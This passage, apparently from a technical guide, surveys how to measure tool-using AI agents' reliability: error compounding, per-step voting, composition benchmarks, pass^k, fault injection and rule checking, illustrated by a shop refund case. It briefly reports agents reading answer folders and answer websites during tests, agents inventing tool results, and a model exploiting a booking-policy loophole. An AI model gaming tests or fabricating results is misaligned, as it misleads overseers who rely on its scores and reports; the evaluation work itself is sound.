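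As a chain of actions gets longer, the expected number of errors grows linearly, while the chance of completing the chain without any falls exponentially. An agent with 98% accuracy makes an average of two wrong actions in 100 steps and four in 200, but its chance of making none falls from 13% to 2%. The expected number of errors may be the more useful measure for a report that can tolerate a few inaccuracies, but a shop using an agent for a chain that ends in a payment needs to know the chance that every necessary step was right.

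In the experiments, models with seven or eight billion parameters had a distortion of about 0.5 per step. Fan and colleagues report that putting more weight on similarity of meaning reduced distortion by 80%, but this changes only how the score measures a response. They also recommend checking against a trusted source about every nine steps. They derived this interval by assuming that each response keeps 70% of its influence from one step to the next, which was also the standard setting in their experiments. Another agent may need a different interval.

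### Voting on every step

An agent can also correct errors before they spread. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The paper's system, MAKER, made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode.

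Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but none of the earlier conversation. The system sampled each move several times and accepted an answer once it led every other answer by three votes. It discarded responses that were too long or in the wrong format.

If the votes are independent, each is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to one rival answer, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

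> P(right answer wins) = 1 / ( 1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ )

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect run:

| Lead required (k) | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step. But each step must be small. If each call had to produce many moves, two responses would rarely match exactly, and the number of responses needed to reach agreement would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call. Even with one move per call, the full run needed more than three million responses.

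Voting doesn't help if the votes share a mistake. In a trial on 10,000 moves, no move was wrong in both of two separate runs. In the full run, however, some moves were much harder than others, and one took 18 rounds. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding badly formatted responses, instead of repairing them, reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about harnesses that repair malformed arguments, because a format error may be a sign that the content is wrong too.

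Sinha and colleagues had less success with voting. On the running sum, a majority vote at each turn improved Gemma3 12B only slightly and helped less than reasoning did. One likely reason voting worked better in MAKER is that its calls didn't include the earlier conversation, so past answers couldn't influence new ones.

MAKER's task also suited the method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, the model needed to know only the position of the disks, and a short conventional program could have solved the puzzle. The result shows that a model can carry out a very long, known procedure without error, but not that it can find the procedure itself.

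The shop could have the model vote on which item Dana means before the refund workflow pays anything. Suppose the model picks the right item 97% of the time when it reads her message repeatedly. Requiring one item to lead by three votes would reduce the chance of a wrong choice from 3% to about 0.003%. But if the 3% is an average over customers, and the model consistently misreads three messages in every hundred, most votes on those messages will go to the wrong item. The shop can tell these cases apart by running the same complaints several times.

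Voting also can't make up for a step that the model is bad at. *LEAD* (2026) tested voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two sets of pieces swap places. Even with 32 votes per step, o4-mini's accuracy was limited mainly by mistakes in working out the position after a move, not in choosing the move. *LEAD* calls this limit the "atomic competence barrier". Ordinary code can update a board without error, so a deterministic action could do that part of the step, and the model would only have to choose the move.

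## Benchmarks for combining tools

A developer choosing a model for an agent can start with published benchmarks, but a good score on single calls is a poor guide to whether the model can chain them. A test of composition needs four things that a test of single calls can leave out:

- arguments that the model can get only from the result of an earlier call;
- actions that change the state on which later actions depend;
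- distractor tools, which resemble the right ones but don't do the job;
- a check of the final state, and not only of the calls.

*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) describes a task as a graph, with an arrow from one call to another that uses its result. In Dana's case, arrows run from `find_customer` to `verify_identity`, which needs the customer number, and from `get_order` to `issue_refund`, which needs the kettle's line number and price. No arrow runs from the identity check to the refund, because the refund doesn't use the check's result. A model can therefore get every argument right and still skip the check. A test has to include the shop's rules as well as its tools to catch this mistake.

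### Function calls with and without dependencies

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) gives a model a request and some tool descriptions, then compares the calls it writes with reference calls, ignoring differences in format. The hardest type of single-turn task requires several calls and a choice among several tools. For the shop, such a task might be "Show me order 7719 and find the account for this email address." This takes two calls, and neither needs the other's result. According to Popescu and colleagues, no call in the single-turn tasks depends on the result of another.

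The benchmark's third version added conversations in which the model must track state over several turns. Albayaydh and colleagues report that leading models choose functions well in single-turn tasks but do much worse in these conversations.

NESTFUL consists of tasks in which the output of one tool call becomes the input to another. In a shop, for example, a task might be to find how much more order 7719 cost than order 7702. The model would have to look up both orders and pass the two totals to a subtraction tool. The main score is based on the answer produced by running the calls, so a sequence that differs from the reference also counts if it gives the right answer.

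Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, scored 93.6% on BFCL's single-turn tasks, which are close to solved even for small models, but only 34.5% on NESTFUL. On NESTFUL, it scored 0.98 out of 1 for choosing functions and 0.77 for their parameters, so much of the difficulty was in passing the right values between calls. The leading models of late 2026 are far stronger than Qwen3-8B, so its NESTFUL result doesn't show how well they would do.

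### Chains of a chosen depth

*TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DepthBench, which measures how success changes with the length of a chain. The benchmark has 163 handwritten, deterministic tools. One of the paper's examples of composition is "What is the weather at the destination of my next flight?", which requires the model to look up the flight before the weather.

The depth of a task is the length of its longest chain of calls, from one to six. Some tasks are a single chain, while in others two results feed into one call or one result feeds into several. The distractor tools take similar arguments to the right tools and return the same types of result, so the model can't choose by format alone. For some requests, no tool is suitable and the model should call none.

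The table gives the share of tasks solved at each depth. GPT-5 and the untrained Qwen model saw three worked examples first.

| Depth | GPT-5 | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 85% | 99% |
| 2 | 96% | 72% | 98% |
| 3 | 97% | 60% | 100% |
| 4 | 88% | 70% | 93% |
| 5 | 95% | 58% | 90% |
| 6 | 60% | 50% | 90% |

The small model's success rate falls with depth, though not smoothly, while GPT-5's hardly falls before depth 6. GPT-5 solved 95% of the tasks at depth 5. It would have solved 59% if each call had an independent 90% chance of being right, as the result at depth 1 suggests.

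The drop at depth 6 is weak evidence of a limit on length. Those tasks combine branching shapes that no shallower task contains, so their shape may make them hard. The published percentages also imply that the test set has only ten tasks at that depth, and six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%.

Training made a large difference. The last column shows Qwen3-8B after training on separate tools, with rewards for a valid format, valid arguments, calls that ran and a correct answer. When Kulkarni and colleagues rewarded only the format and the final answer, the model solved 94% of single-call tasks but about 1% of those at depth 2. Since a small model can learn to chain six clean tools, DepthBench is probably easy for the best current models. However, the only leading model in the comparison is GPT-5, from 2025.

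### Conversations under a policy

τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench put the agent in a customer-service job with a written policy. As Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) describe them in *ShellBench*, a benchmark of their own, both tests compare the database at the end of the conversation with the one that a correct run would leave.

Dana's complaint would make a typical task. A language model plays Dana and gives the order number and PIN when the agent asks. The benchmark checks the final state of the database, so the agent can take any sensible route. A refund of €65 leaves the wrong amount there, so the run fails. But a run that breaks the rules by skipping the identity check and refunds €40 can pass, because that violation may leave no trace in the database.

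In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, both the agent and the customer have tools. The agent might be able to inspect an account while only the customer can change a setting on the phone, so the agent has to explain what to do and then check that the change worked.

### Long tasks over many applications

*The Tool Decathlon* (2025), usually called Toolathlon, has 108 tasks and more than 600 tools in 32 applications. The applications are real software with realistic data, and the instructions are often vague, like requests from a busy person. A task in this style might be to find the unpaid invoices in an inbox, enter them in a spreadsheet and remind the customers to pay. A program then checks the files and the changes in each application. Claude models typically need 20 to 26 turns per task.

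Zapier's AutomationBench simulates companies that use 47 applications in total. The agent gets one instruction, searches for the right functions, and makes dozens of calls that depend on one another. It also has to follow several layers of company policy and ignore deliberately misleading records. The agent passes a task only if every check of the final state succeeds.

### Which tests are close to solved

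The table below combines scores from several sources. The τ²-bench scores come from LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* and *Tau2 Retail*. The airline score comes from *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which uses a cleaned-up set of tasks. Anthropic reported the two results for Claude Opus 5 and the AutomationBench result. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* lists the score for HANDBOOK.md, a set of 65 professional tasks that the agent must complete under standing company policies. MCP Atlas tests multi-step work across servers that use the Model Context Protocol.

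| Benchmark | Score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, telecom | 99.3% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| τ²-bench, retail | 91.9% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| MCP Atlas | 85.8% | Claude Opus 5 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | 80.6% | Claude Opus 5 |
| τ-bench, airline | 79.5% | GPT-5.5 |
| HANDBOOK.md | 52.3% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| AutomationBench | 31.4% | Claude Fable 5.1 |

The telecom tasks can no longer separate good models from better ones, and the retail tasks are close to that point. AutomationBench and HANDBOOK.md are far from solved. Both require the agent to apply company policy throughout a long task, and AutomationBench also includes misleading records, but neither result isolates which of these makes the tasks difficult. Newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, may already score higher.

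All-or-nothing scoring can also make a model look further from success than it is. On a legal benchmark scored this way, Claude Opus 5 met 94% of the individual criteria but passed only 24% of the tasks. All-or-nothing scoring is still right for a chain of actions that ends in a payment, where one missed condition can spoil the result.

Toolathlon's scores have risen fast, but better models account for only part of the rise. The best model in October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 38.6% of the tasks. According to Agentpedia, a website that repeats figures from Anthropic's system cards, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.9% on the original benchmark. The same model scored 79.9% on Toolathlon-Verified, which was released in June 2026 after people had reviewed every instruction, answer and checker. The two runs may have used different settings, but the 20-point gap suggests that many of the recorded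 failures were due to faults in the test. Albayaydh and colleagues warn more generally that some of agents' apparent progress comes from correcting earlier measurement errors.

Even the verified version has two scores for Opus 4.8. The public leaderboard gives it 76.2% because the harness produced no output in 11 of 324 runs, and the leaderboard counts those runs as failures. Anthropic's own harness had no such runs. A gap of three or four points between models' scores on different leaderboards may therefore not reflect any difference between the models.

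### ShellBench: 84,600 attempts at everyday tasks

Koc and colleagues derived ShellBench's 100 tasks from patterns in more than ten million requests to personal assistants. An agent typically starts with about 188 files, including old notices, conflicting records and sometimes phishing emails. Ten tasks have ordinary code tests. For the other 90, a language model judges the results against a total of 721 criteria, 340 for correctness and 381 for safety. An attempt passes only if it meets all the criteria for its task.

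In one task, agents must find a restaurant that a group can afford and reach in time, and where everyone can eat. A saved web page lists one bistro as open, but an email confirms a private party there that evening. The answer must also name the files that established the budget and the timing. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed in only 220, and 518 attempts failed solely because the agent didn't name the required files.

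The December 2026 edition reports results for every pairing of 19 models with five harnesses except one. Each pairing attempted every task three times at each of three effort settings. There were more attempts than the 53,100 in the November edition.

| Outcome | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 36,301 | 42.9% |
| Failed on correctness only | 33,858 | 40.0% |
| Failed on safety only | 4,560 | 5.4% |
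| Failed on both | 9,870 | 11.7% |
| Unresolved | 11 | under 0.1% |

Of the 40,871 attempts that met every correctness criterion, 4,560 (11.2%) broke at least one safety criterion, so a test that checked only correctness would have passed them. The share ranged from 4.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 23.0% for GLM-5.3 Flash.

The "safety" criteria cover a wide range of failures. One forbids recommending a duplicate payment, and 340 of 846 attempts failed it. Another requires a plan for a child's school pickup, and 646 attempts failed it. An agent could fail the second by leaving the pickup out. Koc and colleagues did not measure how much harm any of these failures would cause.

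The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with human reviewers on 90% of 278 sampled decisions, but the reviewers confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures it reported, and 81 of the 84 safety passes. Because it erred in both directions, the true share could be higher or lower than 11%. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the models tested and had helped the researchers screen the tasks for difficulty.

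#### Models compared with harnesses

Across the 18 models that ran in every harness, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of harness. The best and worst models in the same harness were typically 47.9 percentage points apart, while the best and worst harnesses for the same model were typically 8.3 points apart. Among the five best models, however, the two gaps were similar, at 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between harnesses.

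| Harness | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi | 65.3% | 61.0% | 62.6% | 60.6% | 54.6% |
| Hermes | 64.7% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 60.6% | 61.1% |
| OpenClaw | 62.4% | 60.0% | 63.0% | 59.6% | 60.0% |
| Claude Code | 55.4% | 63.0% | 53.2% | 56.6% | 54.1% |
| Codex | 64.7% | 60.0% | 63.6% | 56.8% | 63.7% |
| Average | 62.5% | 61.9% | 61.4% | 58.8% | 58.7% |

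No harness was best for all five models. Claude Fable 5.2 led in Claude Code by more than six points, while GPT-6 Astra led in Pi and Codex. A developer choosing among the top models should therefore test each in the harness that will run it. The gap between these models is narrow partly because they were selected for having the five highest scores. At the highest effort setting, GPT-6.2 Astra had the best average, at 66.4%.

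Broken runs may explain some of the differences between harnesses. Gemini 4 Carbon failed every criterion in about 13% of its attempts in Pi and Claude Code, compared with 0.3% or less in Hermes and OpenClaw. Koc and colleagues take such attempts to mean that the agent delivered nothing, but they can't tell from their data whether the model, the harness or the infrastructure caused the failures.

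The leading models differed more in price than in success rate. GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $0.19 per attempt and GPT-6 Astra about $1.10, but their average success rates were only 1.1 points apart.

ShellBench measures how well a model and its harness complete a whole job, mostly using files and a command line. Unlike DepthBench, it can't show whether a failure came from chaining actions or from misreading a document.

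### One accepted answer where several are right

Scoring that accepts only the reference sequence rejects other correct sequences. On NESTFUL, Qwen3-8B reached the right answer in 34.5% of tasks but matched the full reference sequence in only 24.6%, so strict matching would have rejected more than a quarter of its successes. It would also have hidden any recovery from an early mistake.

Training can also penalize valid alternatives to a reference solution. When Kulkarni and colleagues rewarded a model for resembling the reference, it solved none of the tasks at depths 5 and 6. They attribute this to the penalties, since valid alternatives become more common as chains get longer.

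Checking the final state works only if the designers thought of every acceptable outcome. In one airline task, a customer wants to change a basic economy booking, which the airline doesn't allow, and the designers expected the agent to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 instead upgraded the cabin and then changed the flights. Anthropic described this solution as "insightful (and legitimate)", as quoted in dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025). An airline might consider it a loophole and would then need to rule it out in its policy. Either way, the model's failing score doesn't show that it couldn't combine the tools.

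### Simulated users

The model that plays the customer can make mistakes, such as giving the wrong order number or ending the conversation early, and the agent may then fail a task that it could have completed. The simulated customer's wording can also vary, so two runs of the same task may differ even if the agent's own model and tools are deterministic. Real customers may be less patient and less clear than a model following instructions, so the tests may also overstate how well the agent will perform. The shop should read a sample of failed conversations before concluding that the agent caused the failures, and include real complaints in its tests.

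### Contamination

A model may have seen a benchmark's tasks or answers in training. They can also leak through the harness. Princeton had to drop one agent design's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the design's worked examples included tasks from the test.

Benchmark designers' two main defences are keeping some tasks private, as AutomationBench does for its leaderboard, and regular maintenance. For version 4.0 of its command-line benchmark, Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks and repaired 19 others. It removed two of the eight because their solutions had become public and two because every recent model solved them every time. Scores from different versions of a benchmark are therefore not comparable unless someone has rerun the older models.

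### Test tools that are cleaner than real ones

DepthBench's deterministic tools make it easy to attribute a failure to the model, but real tools can time out or run a request twice. GPT-5.4 scored 98.9% on τ²-bench's telecom tasks but only 45.3% on tasks in which Tian and colleagues deliberately broke the tools. The tasks differ, so broken tools may not explain the whole gap, but a developer who saw only the first score would have no warning of the second.

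Real applications make a test more realistic but harder to keep accurate. One of Toolathlon's checkers still requires the old name of a renamed code repository, so a correct answer can fail. To keep results stable, Anthropic runs the benchmark with a saved copy of the financial data instead of the live feed.

The shop can use both kinds of test. Testing the model on fault-free copies of the shop's five tools would show how often it picks the wrong item or leaves out a step. Running the same complaints again with lost replies, delayed payments and archived orders would show how much its performance drops when the tools don't work as expected.

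## Measuring whether an agent is reliable enough

These tests give the shop a list of runs that passed or failed, but someone still has to decide whether the agent may handle real refunds. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions the claim covers, and evidence from those conditions. For example, the shop might want to claim that, with its current model, instructions and tools, the agent mishandles fewer than 1% of complaints about damaged goods.

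### A test plan for the shop

1. Write down what counts as a failure, such as a wrong amount, a second payment or a refund without an identity check. Set a limit for each before the first run.
2. Draw several hundred old complaints at random. Keep rare, expensive cases such as archived orders in a separate set, so that they don't distort the overall failure rate.
3. Run each complaint several times, resetting the shop's data before every run.
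4. Run the complaints again with reworded messages, and with harmless changes to the tools, such as a different date format.
5. Run them again with faults in the tools.
6. Save every trace, and judge each run by its trace and the shop's records.
7. Compare the results with the limits, and repeat the affected tests whenever the model, instructions or tools change.

The new wording in step 4 should resemble real messages. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton had a model write five versions of each instruction, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.

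Vudathala (2026), in *Agentic AI Reliability*, warns against judging runs by the agent's own account of what it did and against letting the agent see the expected answer. The second mistake is easy to make by accident. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that agents in the group's tests had access to a folder containing the answers, and often went straight to websites that published them.

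### Succeeding on every attempt

An average success rate doesn't show whether the agent handles the same complaint correctly every time. The usual measure of this is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. If it succeeded in c of n test runs, the estimate is

> pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose the agent gets Dana's refund right in six of eight runs, a success rate of 75%. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, and 15 of them contain no failure, so the estimated pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%.

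Raising the success rate to the fourth power gives 32%, but this method overestimates pass^k on average. The formula with combinations is correct on average but very imprecise for a single task. Dana's estimate would be 50% with one more success and 7% with one fewer. The shop should therefore average the estimates over many complaints.

*AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs. It estimates the agent's pass^8 at 2.2% and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. That is too pessimistic, because the chance is 17% if the agent's true success rate is 80% for every user.

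By contrast, pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. In Dana's case, the estimated pass@4 is 100%, because only two of the eight runs failed, so any four include a success. The measure is useful for a programmer who can test several answers and keep the best, but not for the shop, which can't send several refunds and then choose the correct one.

Repeating runs also separates occasional failures from constant ones. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks passed at least once in five repeats, but only 12 of them passed every time. If an agent fails on a complaint in every run, it probably lacks information or has a misleading instruction. An agent can also make the same error every time, so *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a medical test, divides cases where the runs agree into those that are always right and those that repeat an error.

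### How many runs a claim needs

If the true failure rate is f, then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a test without failures leaves open at 95% confidence:

> f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 300 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1%.

| Claim about the failure rate, at 95% confidence | Runs needed, with no failures |
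|---|---|
| below 10% | 29 |
| below 5% | 59 |
| below 1% | 299 |
| below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| below 0.01% | 29,956 |

A single failure raises the number needed for the 1% claim from 299 to 473.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent samples of the complaints the agent will receive. Running 30 complaints ten times each also gives 300 runs, but they are much weaker evidence. Suppose the agent always fails on 3% of complaints and never on the others. A sample of 30 complaints has a 40% chance of including none that the agent fails on, and repeating them won't reveal the problem. With 300 different complaints, that chance is about 0.01%. The shop should therefore use most of its budget on different complaints, and repeat enough of them to see how much the results vary.

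### Injecting faults

A random sample contains few timeouts or half-finished actions, so the shop has to cause them deliberately. Reliability engineers call this accelerated testing, and Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating it on the riskiest conditions.

To estimate how often a fault will cause failures in normal operation, the shop has to multiply the resulting failure rate by how often the fault occurs. If 2% of real runs include a timeout and the agent fails in 10% of test runs with one, timeouts cause about 0.2% of real runs to fail. Measuring such a small rate directly would take thousands of runs.

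The choice of faults can determine a test's result. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models handled tool failures almost perfectly, while the best model that Tian and colleagues tested with broken tools solved only about half its tasks. One reason may be that the faults in Rabanser's study were mild. Its published code triggers a fault in 20% of calls but then retries up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third, so only about 2% of calls return a fault to the model. The code also never produces a timeout for an action that has already run, and that kind of timeout can lead an agent to pay Dana twice.

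The shop should include faults that produce no error message. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents sometimes invent results even when they receive an error message, and notes that a result cut short gives them no error to react to. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) replaces an argument with a wrong but valid one and compares the run with a clean run of the same task. In the shop, a test could pass order 7791 instead of 7719 and check whether the agent notices that the order contains no kettle.

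### Princeton's twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues drew on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to divide reliability into four dimensions. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models attempted 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks and 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. The researchers ran each task five times and switched off sampling where the model allowed it.

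The ranges in the table come from the tracker's overall leaderboard. A score of 1 is best.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Range over 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Action mix | whether runs use each action equally often | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Action order | whether runs use actions in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
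| | Resources | how steady cost, time and number of calls are | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | accuracy with tool failures, relative to normal | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | accuracy with changed formats and field names, relative to normal | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Wording | accuracy with reworded instructions, relative to normal | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | whether stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
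| | Discrimination | whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | how close confidence is to the result of each task | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | how mild the violations are when they occur | 0.39–0.88 |

For a task with success rate p, outcome consistency is

> (2p − 1)²

Six successes in eight runs give a score of (1.5 − 1)² = 0.25, and an even split gives 0. An agent that always fails scores 1, as does one that always succeeds. Claude 3 Haiku solved only 20.5% of the airline tasks but scored 0.76 for outcome consistency.

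The preprint used a faulty formula that gave a score of 0 to every task without a unanimous result. In an earlier post in *New Paper*, three of the researchers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. Those figures are now out of date.

The metric for action order compares two successful traces by counting the edits that turn one into the other, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one action:

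> 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer trace)

Suppose an agent handles Dana's complaint in the usual five steps in one run, but in another it reads the order first, before finding the customer. Moving `get_order` takes two edits, a removal and an addition, so the sequence score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Both runs use the same mix of actions, so the action-mix score is 1. Most of the agents likewise chose much the same actions from run to run but varied their order.

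### Accuracy rose much more than reliability

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose rapidly. They found moderate improvement in reliability on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

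I think the overall score exaggerates this contrast. Robustness makes up a third of the average, and it had little room to rise because it was already close to its maximum for many older models. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, largely because it failed the same tasks each time. The six most accurate agents were also the six most reliable.

The separate metrics are more useful to the shop. Rewording an instruction hurt several models more than tool failures did. Calibration improved greatly, but on the airline tasks most models' confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Sending the agent's least confident refunds to staff would therefore catch few of its mistakes. Wrong charges and refunds were also the most common rule violation on those tasks.

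Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average and treat it as a separate requirement, because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that causes serious harm in 1% of runs and none in the rest would have a safety score of 0.99. That is higher than any agent's overall score, so including it would make the agent look more reliable.

Even the safety score combines how often violations occur with how bad they are. The study gives a minor violation a quarter of the weight of a severe one, so an agent with minor violations in 20% of tasks and an agent with severe ones in 5% both score 0.95. The shop should count each kind of violation separately. The scores also depend on the judgment of GPT-4o, an older model that checked the traces for violations.

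### Objections and newer models

The researchers raise several objections to their own conclusion in the post. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective, and reliability may still be improving quickly even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, though they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last. Reliability might also stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, but they put that accuracy at 99.9% to 99.999% for unsupervised work with high stakes.

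Later tests suggest that the strongest models have become much more consistent. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran 19 models five times on 467 tasks with long chains of dependent calls. For the leading models, pass^5 was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below the average success rate, compared with 26.3 points for the small GPT-5.4 mini.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each and reported pass^20, the share of tasks solved in all 20 runs. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46.3% of runs and had a pass^20 of 11.8%, while the newer GPT-6 Astra reached 58.3% and 46.9%. Consistent success rose much more than average success, the reverse of the Princeton pattern, although pass^20 gives no credit for consistent failure. Another strong model, Kimi-K3, was less consistent than GPT-6 Astra, solving 93.9% of the tasks at least once but only 17.6% in all 20 runs.

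These pass^20 figures are somewhat too high because the benchmark raises each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on 44 tasks, or 8.7%.

Agents may have more trouble judging when they are right. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applied the Princeton metrics to a test of reproducing scientific results. The most accurate agent also had the most consistent outcomes. Across all runs, however, the agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%.

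Chatbots still make occasional mistakes on easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4% on a new Google DeepMind exam that measures how consistently chatbots get easy questions right.

### Looking inside a successful run

A run can reach the right final state even if some of its actions were invalid. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a way to measure this. A prefix is the first k actions of a run. It is executable if every action in it uses an available tool, has valid arguments, meets the tool's preconditions and is accepted by the system. If one action is rejected, every prefix that includes it is non-executable, even if the agent recovers. The main measure is the share of runs in which every prefix was executable.

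In one example, an agent asked to delete a contact passes the phone number to a tool that requires the contact's identifier. The tool rejects the call, and the agent then looks up the identifier and deletes the contact. The final state is correct, but the run still counts as broken at its first step.

The table shows some of the results on 200 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard. In both designs, the model wrote a plan before acting. In one design, a second model call checked the plan before the model acted.

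| Model | Plan checked first | Every prefix executable | Task succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | no | 47% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 94% | 94% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | no | 5% | 74% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | yes | 88% | 79% |

The two GPT-5.4 agents had similar final success rates, but one made an invalid call in more than half of its runs. Without the plan check, Llama-4 Maverick succeeded 148 times, 138 of them after a rejected call. Checking the plan did not consistently improve results on airline and retail tasks.

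An agent that makes many rejected calls depends on its tools to catch its mistakes. A rejected call usually changes nothing, so the shop might accept a few. But if the wrong number in a call happened to match another contact, the tool would delete that contact instead.

Rezaeian and colleagues also record how far each run got before its first invalid action. If a five-step refund run first goes wrong at step four, it scores 3/5. The score helps the shop tell an early failed lookup from a failure after the payment.

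An executable run can still be wrong. With the shop's original tools, every action in Dana's faulty trace would run, so the trace would get a perfect score despite the missing identity check and the €65 refund. With the full refund contract, the tool would reject the payment, and the measure would record the rejection. The measure can therefore detect more errors when the tools enforce more of the shop's rules. Rezaeian and colleagues ran each task only once per model and design, so their results don't show how much runs of the same task vary.

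### When different traces are harmless

Two correct runs can follow different paths. For example, reading Dana's order before finding her account changes nothing in the shop's records. Rabanser and colleagues accept that developers who value flexibility may leave trace consistency out of the score. But varied traces are harder to audit, and some runs may cost far more than others.

The similarity score doesn't distinguish harmless variation from dangerous variation. The reordered trace, which was harmless, scored 0.6 against the usual one. A trace that skips the identity check but refunds the correct €40 scores higher, at 0.8, because it differs by only one removed action.

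A better test for the shop is whether both runs make the same changes to its records, after the same required checks and at an acceptable cost. By that standard, the order of lookups usually doesn't matter, but the identity check must come before the refund.

### Setting a limit for release

The acceptable failure rate depends on what a failure costs. Suppose the agent saves the shop €4 of staff time on each complaint, and a wrong refund costs €80 on average, including the work of sorting it out. At a failure rate of 5%, the mistakes cost as much as the agent saves, so the acceptable rate must be lower. If paying an impostor costs €2,000, the break-even rate for that failure alone is 0.2%, and showing that the agent is below it takes 1,497 runs without such a payment.

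*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum scores before the runs, which keeps anyone from lowering them after seeing the results. It also recommends keeping the metrics separate, so that a good score on one can't make up for a bad score on another.

The limits also depend on supervision. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if it works alone. Testing before release can't establish the highest levels of reliability, since demonstrating 99.999% reliability would take about 300,000 runs without a failure. The shop can start with a low cap on refunds, check a random sample of real cases against its records, and raise the cap as the evidence grows.

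In the fixed refund workflow, ordinary software tests cover the identity check and the price, so the shop needs repeated runs mainly for the two tasks left to the model, reading the complaint and picking the item.

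## Writing rules for action sequences and checking them before a run

Tests cover only the runs that somebody tries, but a rule such as "no refund before an identity check" should hold in every run. Before the agent handles any complaints, software can sometimes prove that the rule will hold, provided a developer has written it in a form the software can check.

### Writing the rule

The usual notation is linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not" (written ¬). In 2013, De Giacomo and Vardi published a version for finite traces, such as an agent's runs. *DeepDFA* (2026) gives the full list of operators, but four are enough for most rules about actions.

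| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X a ("next") | there is a next step, and a is true there |
| F a ("eventually") | a is true now or at some later step |
| G a ("always") | a is true now and at every later step |
| a U b ("until") | b is true now or later, and a is true at every step before that |

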